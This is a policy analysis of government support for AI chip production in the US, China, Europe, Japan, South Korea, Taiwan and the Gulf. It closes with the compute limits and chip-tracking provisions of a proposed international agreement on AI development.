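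Commerce Secretary Lutnick says a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Under a deal with Taiwan announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building an American fab could import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times once the fab was complete. Taiwanese companies agreed to invest $250 billion in return. UDN's *美232半導體關稅？* (2026) reports that on 26 November Taiwan's economics ministry said Washington had still not put the broad tariff forward, and that Taiwan had secured the most favourable treatment in advance.

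The threat of tariffs seems to have done more to promote domestic chip production than the tariff itself. Digital Watch's *US pushes chip manufacturing to boost AI dominance* reports that Trump used tariff threats to extract investment pledges from chipmakers such as TSMC. Some of that money would have come anyway, since TSMC's biggest customers are American and the tax credit pays over a third of a plant's cost. The administration has also tried not to tax the equipment that new fabs need. The tariffs it proposed on 25 November for imports from 14 economies exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking machines, although Chinese technology could face up to 10 percent more, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. The administration has until 11 March 2027 to announce its final decision on the proposal.

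### What American plants can make

American fabs can now make the processor for an advanced AI chip, but not the finished product. The table lists the main projects. For plants not open by early 2026, it gives the companies' target dates from around that time, except for GlobalFoundries, whose date is from October.

| Plant | Product | Production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, first fab | Processors on a refined five-nanometre process | Since late 2024 |
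| TSMC, Phoenix, second fab | Three-nanometre processors | Target 2027 |
| Intel, Chandler, Arizona | Processors on Intel's 18A process, roughly the two-nanometre generation | Since 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Two-nanometre processors | Target 2026 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | Memory chips, including the kind stacked to make HBM | Target 2027 |
| SK Hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM stacking and packaging | Target 2028 |
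| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Packaging of processors with memory | Target 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York, first new fab | Chips on older processes | Target 2029 |

TSMC's first Phoenix fab uses the process family that produces most AI chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC began two-nanometre production in Taiwan late that year, two generations ahead of Phoenix. Intel's process is closer to that level, but Intel mostly uses it for its own computer processors.

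A rough calculation shows how much computing power one fab could add. Each Blackwell processor contains two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, and a wafer holds about 60 such pieces. If 70 percent of them work, a wafer yields 21 processors. A fab that used 10,000 wafers a month for Blackwell would then make 210,000 processors a month, with the computing power of about 480,000 H100s. If their owner networked them all, one month's output could finish a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in about four days.

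But those processors would also need nearly 1.7 million stacks of HBM, which come from Asia. As of early 2026, the chips still went to Taiwan for packaging. Asian suppliers also make most of the base boards for the packages.

The Commerce Department has started to spend more on packaging. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award* describes an October 2026 change to a grant of up to $1.5 billion. GlobalFoundries may now use up to $955 million of it for packaging and chips that communicate by light, among other things. The company plans to become the first American source of silicon interposers, the thin slabs that carry signals between a processor and its memory. It stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018, so it cannot make AI processors, but supplying interposers could raise the output of finished AI chips because the packaging that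 uses them is in short supply.

GlobalFoundries will also operate two new fabs that Japan is financing with up to $21 billion as part of a trade agreement. The United States would have jurisdiction over the fabs, and each should produce about 900,000 wafers a year when fully running. The Commerce Department will take a stake of about 4 percent in the company.

### Land, permits and government purchases

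Data centres do not qualify for the chip tax credit, so the federal government helps them mainly by trying to save them time. An executive order of July 2025 offered faster environmental reviews to data-centre projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also told agencies to open federal land to these projects, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. If the reviews do become shorter, this may add more capacity than most subsidies would, since a late opening was the costliest change in the Carnegie model.

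A government can attach conditions to land it leases out. A January 2025 order by President Biden would have required companies building AI data centres on federal sites to follow security standards and buy some American-made chips. Trump revoked it in the July order.

Federal agencies also support the industry by buying from it, although their orders are small compared with what AI companies spend on chips. The Secure Enclave program guarantees Intel some military business. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Starting in December 2027, agencies may not buy equipment containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers.

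A purchase contract can set conditions for the AI model itself, which fab grants do not. In July 2025, Trump signed an order telling agencies not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" (quoted in WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents*, 2025). An agency could similarly refuse to buy from a developer that broke a limit on training. That would be a weak penalty on its own, because the developer could keep its other customers.

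### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, in the same month. It called for faster construction of data centres and more chipmaking at home, and told the Commerce Department to remove requirements unrelated to chipmaking from CHIPS awards. The White House wanted allies to build on American chips and models, and argued that they would turn to rivals if American companies did not meet foreign demand. It also wanted to deny adversaries advanced computing power and to extend export controls to the component systems inside chipmaking machines.

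The plan is hostile to much international work on AI governance. According to WorldECR, the White House complained that too many efforts by bodies such as the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It accused some of these bodies of giving in to pressure from Chinese companies over standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On export controls, it preferred agreements among selected countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

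These are objections to particular rules and to the bodies that write them. The administration is willing to coordinate international restrictions on its adversaries. The plan recommends tracking the location of advanced chips to keep them out of forbidden countries, and inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need much the same information. But the plan contains no offer to restrict American developers in return, and China would be unlikely to accept a limit without one.

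### The American AI Exports Program

The export programme, whose name now includes "SI" for super intelligence, offers foreign buyers a complete set of American AI products with some government help. The Commerce Department began taking applications in April 2026. It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

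Under the department's notice in the Federal Register (2026), each consortium must offer computing hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications, with an American company in the lead. American content should make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, although a lower share does not automatically disqualify a proposal. Most AI processors still come from Taiwan, so whether hardware reaches 51 percent may depend on how much American design work and server assembly the department counts. The company that owns the AI model must be at least 51 percent American-owned. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also qualify if an American company deploys and supports them and no Chinese-controlled company developed them. The consortium may not include members or subcontractors from countries of concern.

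In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the AI model for a package sold in its own country. The notice calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* instead uses "national champions" for the selected American companies.

Selected consortia get introductions from American diplomats, faster reviews of their export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders. They can ask for loans, guarantees, political risk insurance or government investment, but selection does not entitle them to any of these or to an export licence. From 30 November, companies can also apply for help with a single foreign deal without offering the full package (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

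How much computing capacity the AI exports programme adds abroad depends on whether the deals would have happened without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. In that case, it would mainly affect the terms of sale. Applicants must explain who will build, own and operate the systems they sell. This information would also be useful to inspectors, but companies can ask the department to keep it confidential.

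An exported chip falls under two legal systems, because the host country has authority over the data centre and the United States can set conditions in the export licence. For instance, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out a separate November deal under which Qatar may receive 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 200,000 going to data centres run by American companies.

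### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Members sign a declaration that does not appear to bind them as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The group had 24 members by June 2026. Taiwan has endorsed it and takes part but has not signed the declaration.

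Its practical projects are at an early stage. The Philippine government still has to develop its planned industrial hub and attract investors. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. On 15 November ten countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a further declaration in San Francisco, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed to set up working groups and to help protect sensitive technology from unwanted access or control. The five proposed groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, security hubs and the resilience of AI systems, but not limits on training.

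Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, has said that "there's no ceiling to technology" (IANS, *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). Even so, the group gives governments that control important parts of the chip supply chain a regular place to meet. South Korea has two of the HBM makers, and Japan has essential machines and materials. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan were not among the ten signatories in San Francisco, so any attempt to use the group to control chip production would need more countries than those ten.

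### How each instrument bears on a limit

American conditions mostly concern China, security and where companies build. The Qatar deal caps how many advanced chips Qatar may import, but none of the conditions described above limits how many AI chips companies may make in total or how large a training run may be.

| Instrument | Does it add AI computing capacity or move it? | Whose jurisdiction? | What does the recipient accept? |
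|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS grants and loans | Mostly moves processor production; packaging and memory plants may add capacity | United States | Construction milestones; limits on expansion in China for ten years |
| Investment tax credit | Same, probably on a larger scale | United States | A similar ten-year rule; construction must start by the end of 2026 |
| Federal stake in Intel | Neither directly, since the money was already promised | United States | A passive government shareholder; limits on how Intel uses the funds |
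| Chip tariffs and pledges | Move fabs to the United States; could push data centres abroad | United States for the fabs; the host country for displaced data centres | Investment in return for lower duties |
| Permits and federal land | Add capacity sooner | United States, which is also the landlord on federal sites | Environmental rules and lease terms |
| Government purchasing | Adds a little demand | Mostly the United States | No chips from listed Chinese makers; rules on model behaviour |
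| AI Exports Program | Adds capacity abroad if the deal would not have happened otherwise | Host country, with American control through licences | American content, security measures, no partners from countries of concern |
| Pax Silica | Could add capacity in member countries; too early to measure | Each member country | Political commitments that do not bind like a treaty |

The entries on capacity are the least certain, because they depend on what companies would have built without government help. If TSMC would otherwise have built its Phoenix fabs in Taiwan, the subsidies have moved chip production without increasing it. If TSMC would have built fewer fabs, the subsidies have added wafers, but more wafers lead to more AI chips only if there is enough HBM and packaging. A few hundred million dollars spent on packaging could therefore increase the world's supply of AI chips more than several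 billion spent on another fab.

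## How do China, Europe and other countries promote theirs?

The Chinese government has been trying since 2014 to build the whole chip supply chain at home, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's output of AI chips even more than America's. The European Union, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have narrower aims and support particular kinds of chip plant, while the Gulf states mostly buy finished chips. If one of these countries broke a limit on AI development, foreign suppliers could put pressure on it only while it still needed their machines, parts or chips.

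### China buys shares in its chipmakers

China's main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. The finance ministry, state-owned companies and state banks provide the money. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*, the fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of about $100 billion. It has invested in the memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and in SMIC, China's largest manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. In June 2026 the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

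The $100 billion is not directly comparable with American grants, because a company keeps a grant, while a shareholder may get its money back with a profit. The subsidy in a share purchase is the extra return that a private investor would have demanded, and outsiders can only guess how much that is.

Local governments take even bigger risks. The city of Hefei financed about 80 percent of the first project of CXMT, a memory maker founded in 2016. Between 2023 and 2025 the company lost 21 billion yuan while spending 185 billion, roughly twice its revenue, on research and plants. Few private investors would have waited as long as Hefei has, but CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the memory inside HBM stacks.

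More recent funds combine public money with money from companies that need the chips. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* describes a 3.91 billion yuan fund from June 2026. A CXMT affiliate holds 30 percent of it, a Shanghai government fund 20 percent and an affiliate of the internet company Alibaba about 10 percent. Feng's *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (2026) reports that a month later the state-owned insurer China Life was preparing a $737 million fund.

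### Officials also steer the buyers

Chinese chip designers have a protected market as well as public money. After Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials began pushing companies towards domestic processors, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Late that year they reportedly told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and several provinces offered cheaper electricity to data centres that did so. Nvidia has since delivered small batches of H200s under licence, but they brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue.

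The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designers to supply nearly 90 percent of their home market in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The previous December, it had forecast about 50 percent. Even with this larger domestic share, China's total supply of AI chips could fall. Chinese customers received about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which roughly 1.64 million were domestic. If domestic shipments grow by 83 percent, as TrendForce expects, and make up 90 percent of the market, the total would drop to about 3.3 million, though demand is rising.

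Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, admits that it cannot make enough Ascend processors for its customers in China. The magazine Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of one chip by 60 percent, citing scarce components. It also reports that the leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly for inference. Huawei's Eric Xu defends the policy by saying domestic chips are slower but their supply is guaranteed. American officials make the same insurance argument about Taiwan.

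China's five-year plan for the electronics industry, which runs to 2030, extends the policy to every step of chip production. It covers chip design, design software, manufacturing, packaging, machines and materials, according to *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The plan also supports AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, enough for very large training runs.

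### How many AI chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source of the estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | none given |
| McGuire's median and high scenarios | 400,000 and 800,000 | 1 million and 2 million |
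| Figures from the Chinese news site Guancha | 812,000 | none given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The first three rows come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping American export controls. McGuire presented 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. The later counts by Guancha and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, suggest the figure was about right. These counts deserve more weight than forecasts made halfway through the year.

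But Huawei made those 800,000 chips partly from foreign parts. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained memory from Samsung or SK Hynix and processors from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through a shell company. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI has estimated how many chips each source of memory can support in 2026. The last column below converts these numbers into computing power, using Epoch's estimate that an Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100.

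| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. A little over half of it uses memory that Chinese companies can supply, and only about an eighth uses Chinese HBM. The split is uncertain, especially the smuggled part, which Epoch AI infers from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

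Nvidia is the right comparison for judging who leads, but a limit on training would set an absolute threshold. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the 120,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM could finish a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. The run would probably take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. The software could improve enough within a few years, and a country with 4 percent of Nvidia's output would then have more than enough chips to break a limit of this size.

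### Memory, yields and lithography

CXMT's HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI uses forecasts that the company will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. On those forecasts, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Under an optimistic assumption about new Chinese memory plants, it could make 12 million to 18 million in 2030.

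SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend processors, probably has enough factory capacity for them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for seven-nanometre and finer chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend processors would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. But SMIC is slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months at TSMC for similar processes.

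SMIC also loses more chips to defects. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working chips is roughly

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²).

Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that 70 percent of 137 mm² phone processors work. With the same density of defects, only 18 percent of 665 mm² processors would work, but 35 percent of 400 mm² ones would. Each of the two processors in Huawei's 910C is roughly the larger size, and each of the two in its successor, the 950, is roughly the smaller, so Huawei seems to have given up performance to get more working chips.

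Analysts disagree about whether SMIC's newest process, N+3, is suitable for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a phone chip made with N+3 and concluded that the process's yields were too low for large data-centre processors. Epoch AI, however, believes Huawei uses N+3 for the 950. In September 2026 Huawei announced that systems built around the 950 had entered large-scale commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If Epoch AI is right, SMIC can make such chips in quantity, though Huawei has not published the yields and may be accepting high costs.

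China is furthest behind in lithography. The toolmaker SMEE claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines for printing patterns on wafers are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But the technical details in Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* show that the machines it was promoting print relatively coarse patterns. These machines help China make chips for cars and household goods and can print the less demanding layers of advanced chips.

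SMIC needs immersion machines for its finest patterns, which they print by shining deep-ultraviolet light through water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. SMIC has relied on machines from ASML, but The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun making its own. It aims for five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling* reports that ASML shipped 131 in 2025, and that the Chinese machines perform less well than ASML's and still contain some critical Japanese parts.

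EUV machines would let SMIC print finer patterns in fewer steps. A Chinese prototype was producing EUV light by late 2025 but had not made a working chip, according to TrendForce's (2025) summary of a Reuters investigation. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* suggests an even longer wait, since ASML's customers did not begin mass production with EUV until about 2019, roughly 15 years later. China may need less time because it knows the method works and has recruited former ASML engineers.

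### China's proposals for governing AI

China's proposals for international AI governance combine safety measures with a call for more computing power. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, calls for governments to keep AI under human control and test it for risks. It also opposes using technological monopolies or unilateral pressure to disrupt the AI supply chain. This last point is aimed at American export controls, but it would also complicate a treaty that cut non-members off from chips.

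In July 2025, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The plan proposes shared safety standards, risk assessments and an emergency response system. It also calls on countries to build data centres, computing power, clean energy and networks faster, and to help developing countries get access to them. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai.

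Neither proposal includes a training threshold or a cap on chip production. China might still accept a limit, since it too has reason to fear uncontrolled AI. A framework that Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks. But a cap on computing power would require China to reverse part of its own programme, and negotiators would probably have to offer developing countries something in place of the data centres they had been promised.

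### The European Union

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 was meant to mobilise €43 billion in public and private money and raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 percent to 20 percent by 2030. Most of the public money comes from member states, because the law mainly makes it easier for the European Commission to approve their subsidies. In 2025, the EU's auditors called the 20 percent target unrealistic and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent.

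Its biggest success so far is a fab in Dresden that TSMC is building with the European companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP. Germany is paying €5 billion of the cost, which exceeds €10 billion. The fab should start production in 2027, but its 12- to 28-nanometre processes are better suited to chips for cars and industrial equipment than to AI chips. Germany had also promised Intel about €10 billion for an advanced fab in Magdeburg, which would have been the most important plant for AI, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025.

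Europe has moved faster on AI computing. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 "AI factories", publicly funded centres that give researchers and companies access to supercomputers. One uses JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, that cost about €500 million and has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip is as fast as an H100, JUPITER could finish the training run in the earlier example in a little over ten weeks. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund, but had not chosen sites by early 2026.

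All this computing power depends on American designs and mostly Taiwanese manufacturing. Europe's strength is in chipmaking machines, since ASML makes EUV machines and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. Europe could therefore stop other countries from building advanced fabs, though it has no fabs that make AI chips.

### Japan

Japan is funding Rapidus, a chipmaker founded in 2022, to compete with TSMC. Rapidus is building a two-nanometre fab in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. As of late 2025, the government planned to raise its total support to about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) by the 2027 fiscal year. Private investors have put in far less. Rapidus made its first working two-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027.

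Going from test transistors to a profitable fab is difficult. Intel and Samsung have decades of experience and still struggle to match TSMC's yields, and Rapidus has never run a commercial plant. Japan has therefore also offered TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion for two fabs in Kumamoto, the first of which began mass-producing older types of chip in late 2024. This was a safer use of public money than backing Rapidus, but it leaves a Taiwanese company in control of the technology.

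Rapidus depends on IBM's transistor designs and ASML's machines, and it would need HBM from South Korea or Micron to make a complete AI chip. But Japanese companies dominate the supply of the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires and of several types of chipmaking machine, so a country that wanted to stop Rapidus by withholding supplies would have to consider what Japan could withhold in return.

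### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea already have the plants that other countries are trying to attract, and their policies aim to keep the best technology at home. Taiwan offers chipmakers tax credits of 25 percent on research and 5 percent on advanced machines. It also provides science parks with land, water and electricity. A state fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC, but the company pays for most of its expansion from its profits. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year.

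Taiwan has tightened its informal rule that TSMC must introduce new technology there first. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials said the company's foreign plants should stay two generations behind. The rule preserves Taiwan's "silicon shield", but TSMC still relies on foreign machines and Korean memory. The island also imports nearly all its energy, so a blockade would disrupt the fabs' electricity supply as well as their deliveries.

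South Korea's government hopes for 622 trillion won, more than $400 billion, in private chip investment near Seoul by 2047. Korea JoongAng Daily contrasts this with China's approach because Samsung and SK Hynix bear most of the cost, while the state contributes 17 trillion won in low-interest loans and a 1.1 trillion won fund for the wider industry. Together, the loans and the fund equal less than 3 percent of the planned investment.

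Tax credits reduce this contrast. In 2025 South Korea raised the credit for large chipmakers' investments to 20 percent. If the credit applied to all 622 trillion won, it would be worth about 124 trillion won, almost as much as China's Big Fund has raised since 2014. It will probably be worth much less, because not every cost qualifies and the credit may not last until 2047.

South Korea's main problem may be infrastructure rather than money. The planned plants at Yongin need more than 10 gigawatts of extra electricity and 1.1 million tonnes of water a day. Slow permits and residents' opposition to power lines have delayed the infrastructure. Since so much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from South Korea, these delays could restrict the supply of AI chips everywhere, including the United States.

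### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar promote AI with cheap energy, quick permits and money from state-backed companies. They import advanced chips under American licences rather than making them. Public and commercial spending are hard to separate, because the Saudi company Humain belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund and American companies pay for part of the construction. Microsoft expects its spending in the Emirates from 2023 to 2029 to total $15.2 billion.

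In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Humain and the same number for G42, an Emirati company. McGuire calculated that G42's chips alone had about half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. Epoch AI's higher count for Huawei would make that share smaller, but buying chips still gets a country computing power much faster than building a chip industry. G42 and its American partners are also developing a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which they intended to open in stages from 2026.

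### How much control would foreign suppliers have?

The Gulf states would find it hardest to escape a limit that foreign suppliers enforced. Without new chips, their data centres would fall behind within a few years. Europe could keep making older chips but not AI processors. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could make parts of an AI chip, but each would eventually need new machines or spare parts from ASML.

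China is trying to remove this dependence at every step. If its plans succeed, other countries could no longer stop its production by refusing to sell it something, and they would need its consent to inspect its plants.

China still depends on foreign suppliers. Its advanced fabs run on imported machines, and its own immersion machines contain Japanese parts. Huawei's plan to stack processors relies on bonding machines, whose leading makers are EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Export controls do not cover most of these machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Suppliers could slow China's expansion today, but they would have much less power over fabs that already have their machines. If Chinese replacements arrive around 2030, a limit that relied on foreign suppliers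 would have only a few years to work.

South Korea comes closer than any other American ally to making a complete AI chip by itself. Samsung makes advanced processors, HBM and packages, and the South Korean company Rebellions designs AI chips that use Samsung's processes and memory. But South Korea doesn't make its own EUV machines, and Samsung would risk losing its foreign customers if it helped the government break an agreement.

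Even in the Gulf, suppliers have less control over chips after delivering them. A state with several hundred thousand chips already installed could finish a forbidden training run before a halt in shipments affected it. American companies that operate data centres there could refuse to take part, but a locally run centre would not need their permission.

China could also become an alternative supplier of AI chips. Huawei already sells Ascend chips to a few foreign customers, but gives priority to Chinese buyers. DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, is also considering Malaysia and Egypt, according to Inc. Russia. If Chinese production ever exceeds domestic demand, countries that now need American permission to buy AI chips could turn to China instead.

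## What would an agreement limiting AI development require of chipmakers?

If China could supply the chips that the United States refused to sell, an agreement among American allies alone would not hold for long. The most detailed proposal for a limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), therefore puts the United States and China in charge together. It contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each, and would keep the limits in place for decades if necessary. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

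The draft agreement would let the chip industry keep operating. TSMC, for example, could still make AI chips for Nvidia, but inspectors would track each chip from the fab to the data centre, and chipmakers would need permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy new machines.

### The limits on training and on clusters

Under Article IV, developers could train models with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to show inspectors the code and data beforehand and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree to the run before it began. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, as would more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement.

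The ceiling is low by current standards. The example run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP used earlier is 60 times the ceiling, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is about four times the ceiling. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it, which people could keep using under the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because they wanted to leave some room for better algorithms. Officials could exempt some larger runs, such as those for self-driving cars or medicine.

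To make the ceiling enforceable, Article V would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare it within 120 days and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. About seven of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, or 32 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, provide the same computing power. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory, so some universities would have to move their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

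### How long would 16 chips take?

The time a cluster needs for a training run is

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation).

Sixteen H100s, each running at 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilisation, do 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Either way, someone with a small undeclared cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, within weeks, but would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level that is banned.

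Larger clusters would get there much faster. The table uses the slower assumptions and supposes that one network could connect all the chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest unmonitored cluster | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 24,000, roughly the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
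| 480,000, a month of Blackwell output from the fab in the earlier example | 52 seconds | 87 minutes |

These times explain the proposal to track chips from the fab onwards. A single wafer carries the computing power of about 48 H100s, based on the earlier estimate of 21 working Blackwell processors per wafer. That is three times the limit for an unmonitored cluster. If 100 wafers went missing from a fab that processed 10,000 a month, and were packaged with memory, the resulting chips could finish a banned run in six days. Inspectors would therefore have to account for well over 99 percent of a plant's output.

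Chipmakers' sales would probably depend almost entirely on inference, apart from any exempted training the officials allowed. One training run at the legal maximum takes 1,000 H100s about a month, so even 10,000 such runs a year would occupy fewer than 800,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but don't estimate them.

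An agreement might also limit demand for inference. The authors judged in August 2025 that existing models were probably not capable enough for their use alone to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They warn that if developers trained models that could automate AI research, an agreement would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. Models have improved a good deal since then, so negotiators could not simply rely on that judgement today.

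### Chip sales and machine sales

Under Article VI, inspectors would monitor the production of processors and HBM, then testing, packaging and server assembly, until the finished chips were installed in a declared facility. A plant that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Article V would also require owners to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within a country.

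Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, since the draft presumes approval. But each sale of machines that make, test or package AI chips would need the unanimous consent of an Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy the chips or the machines.

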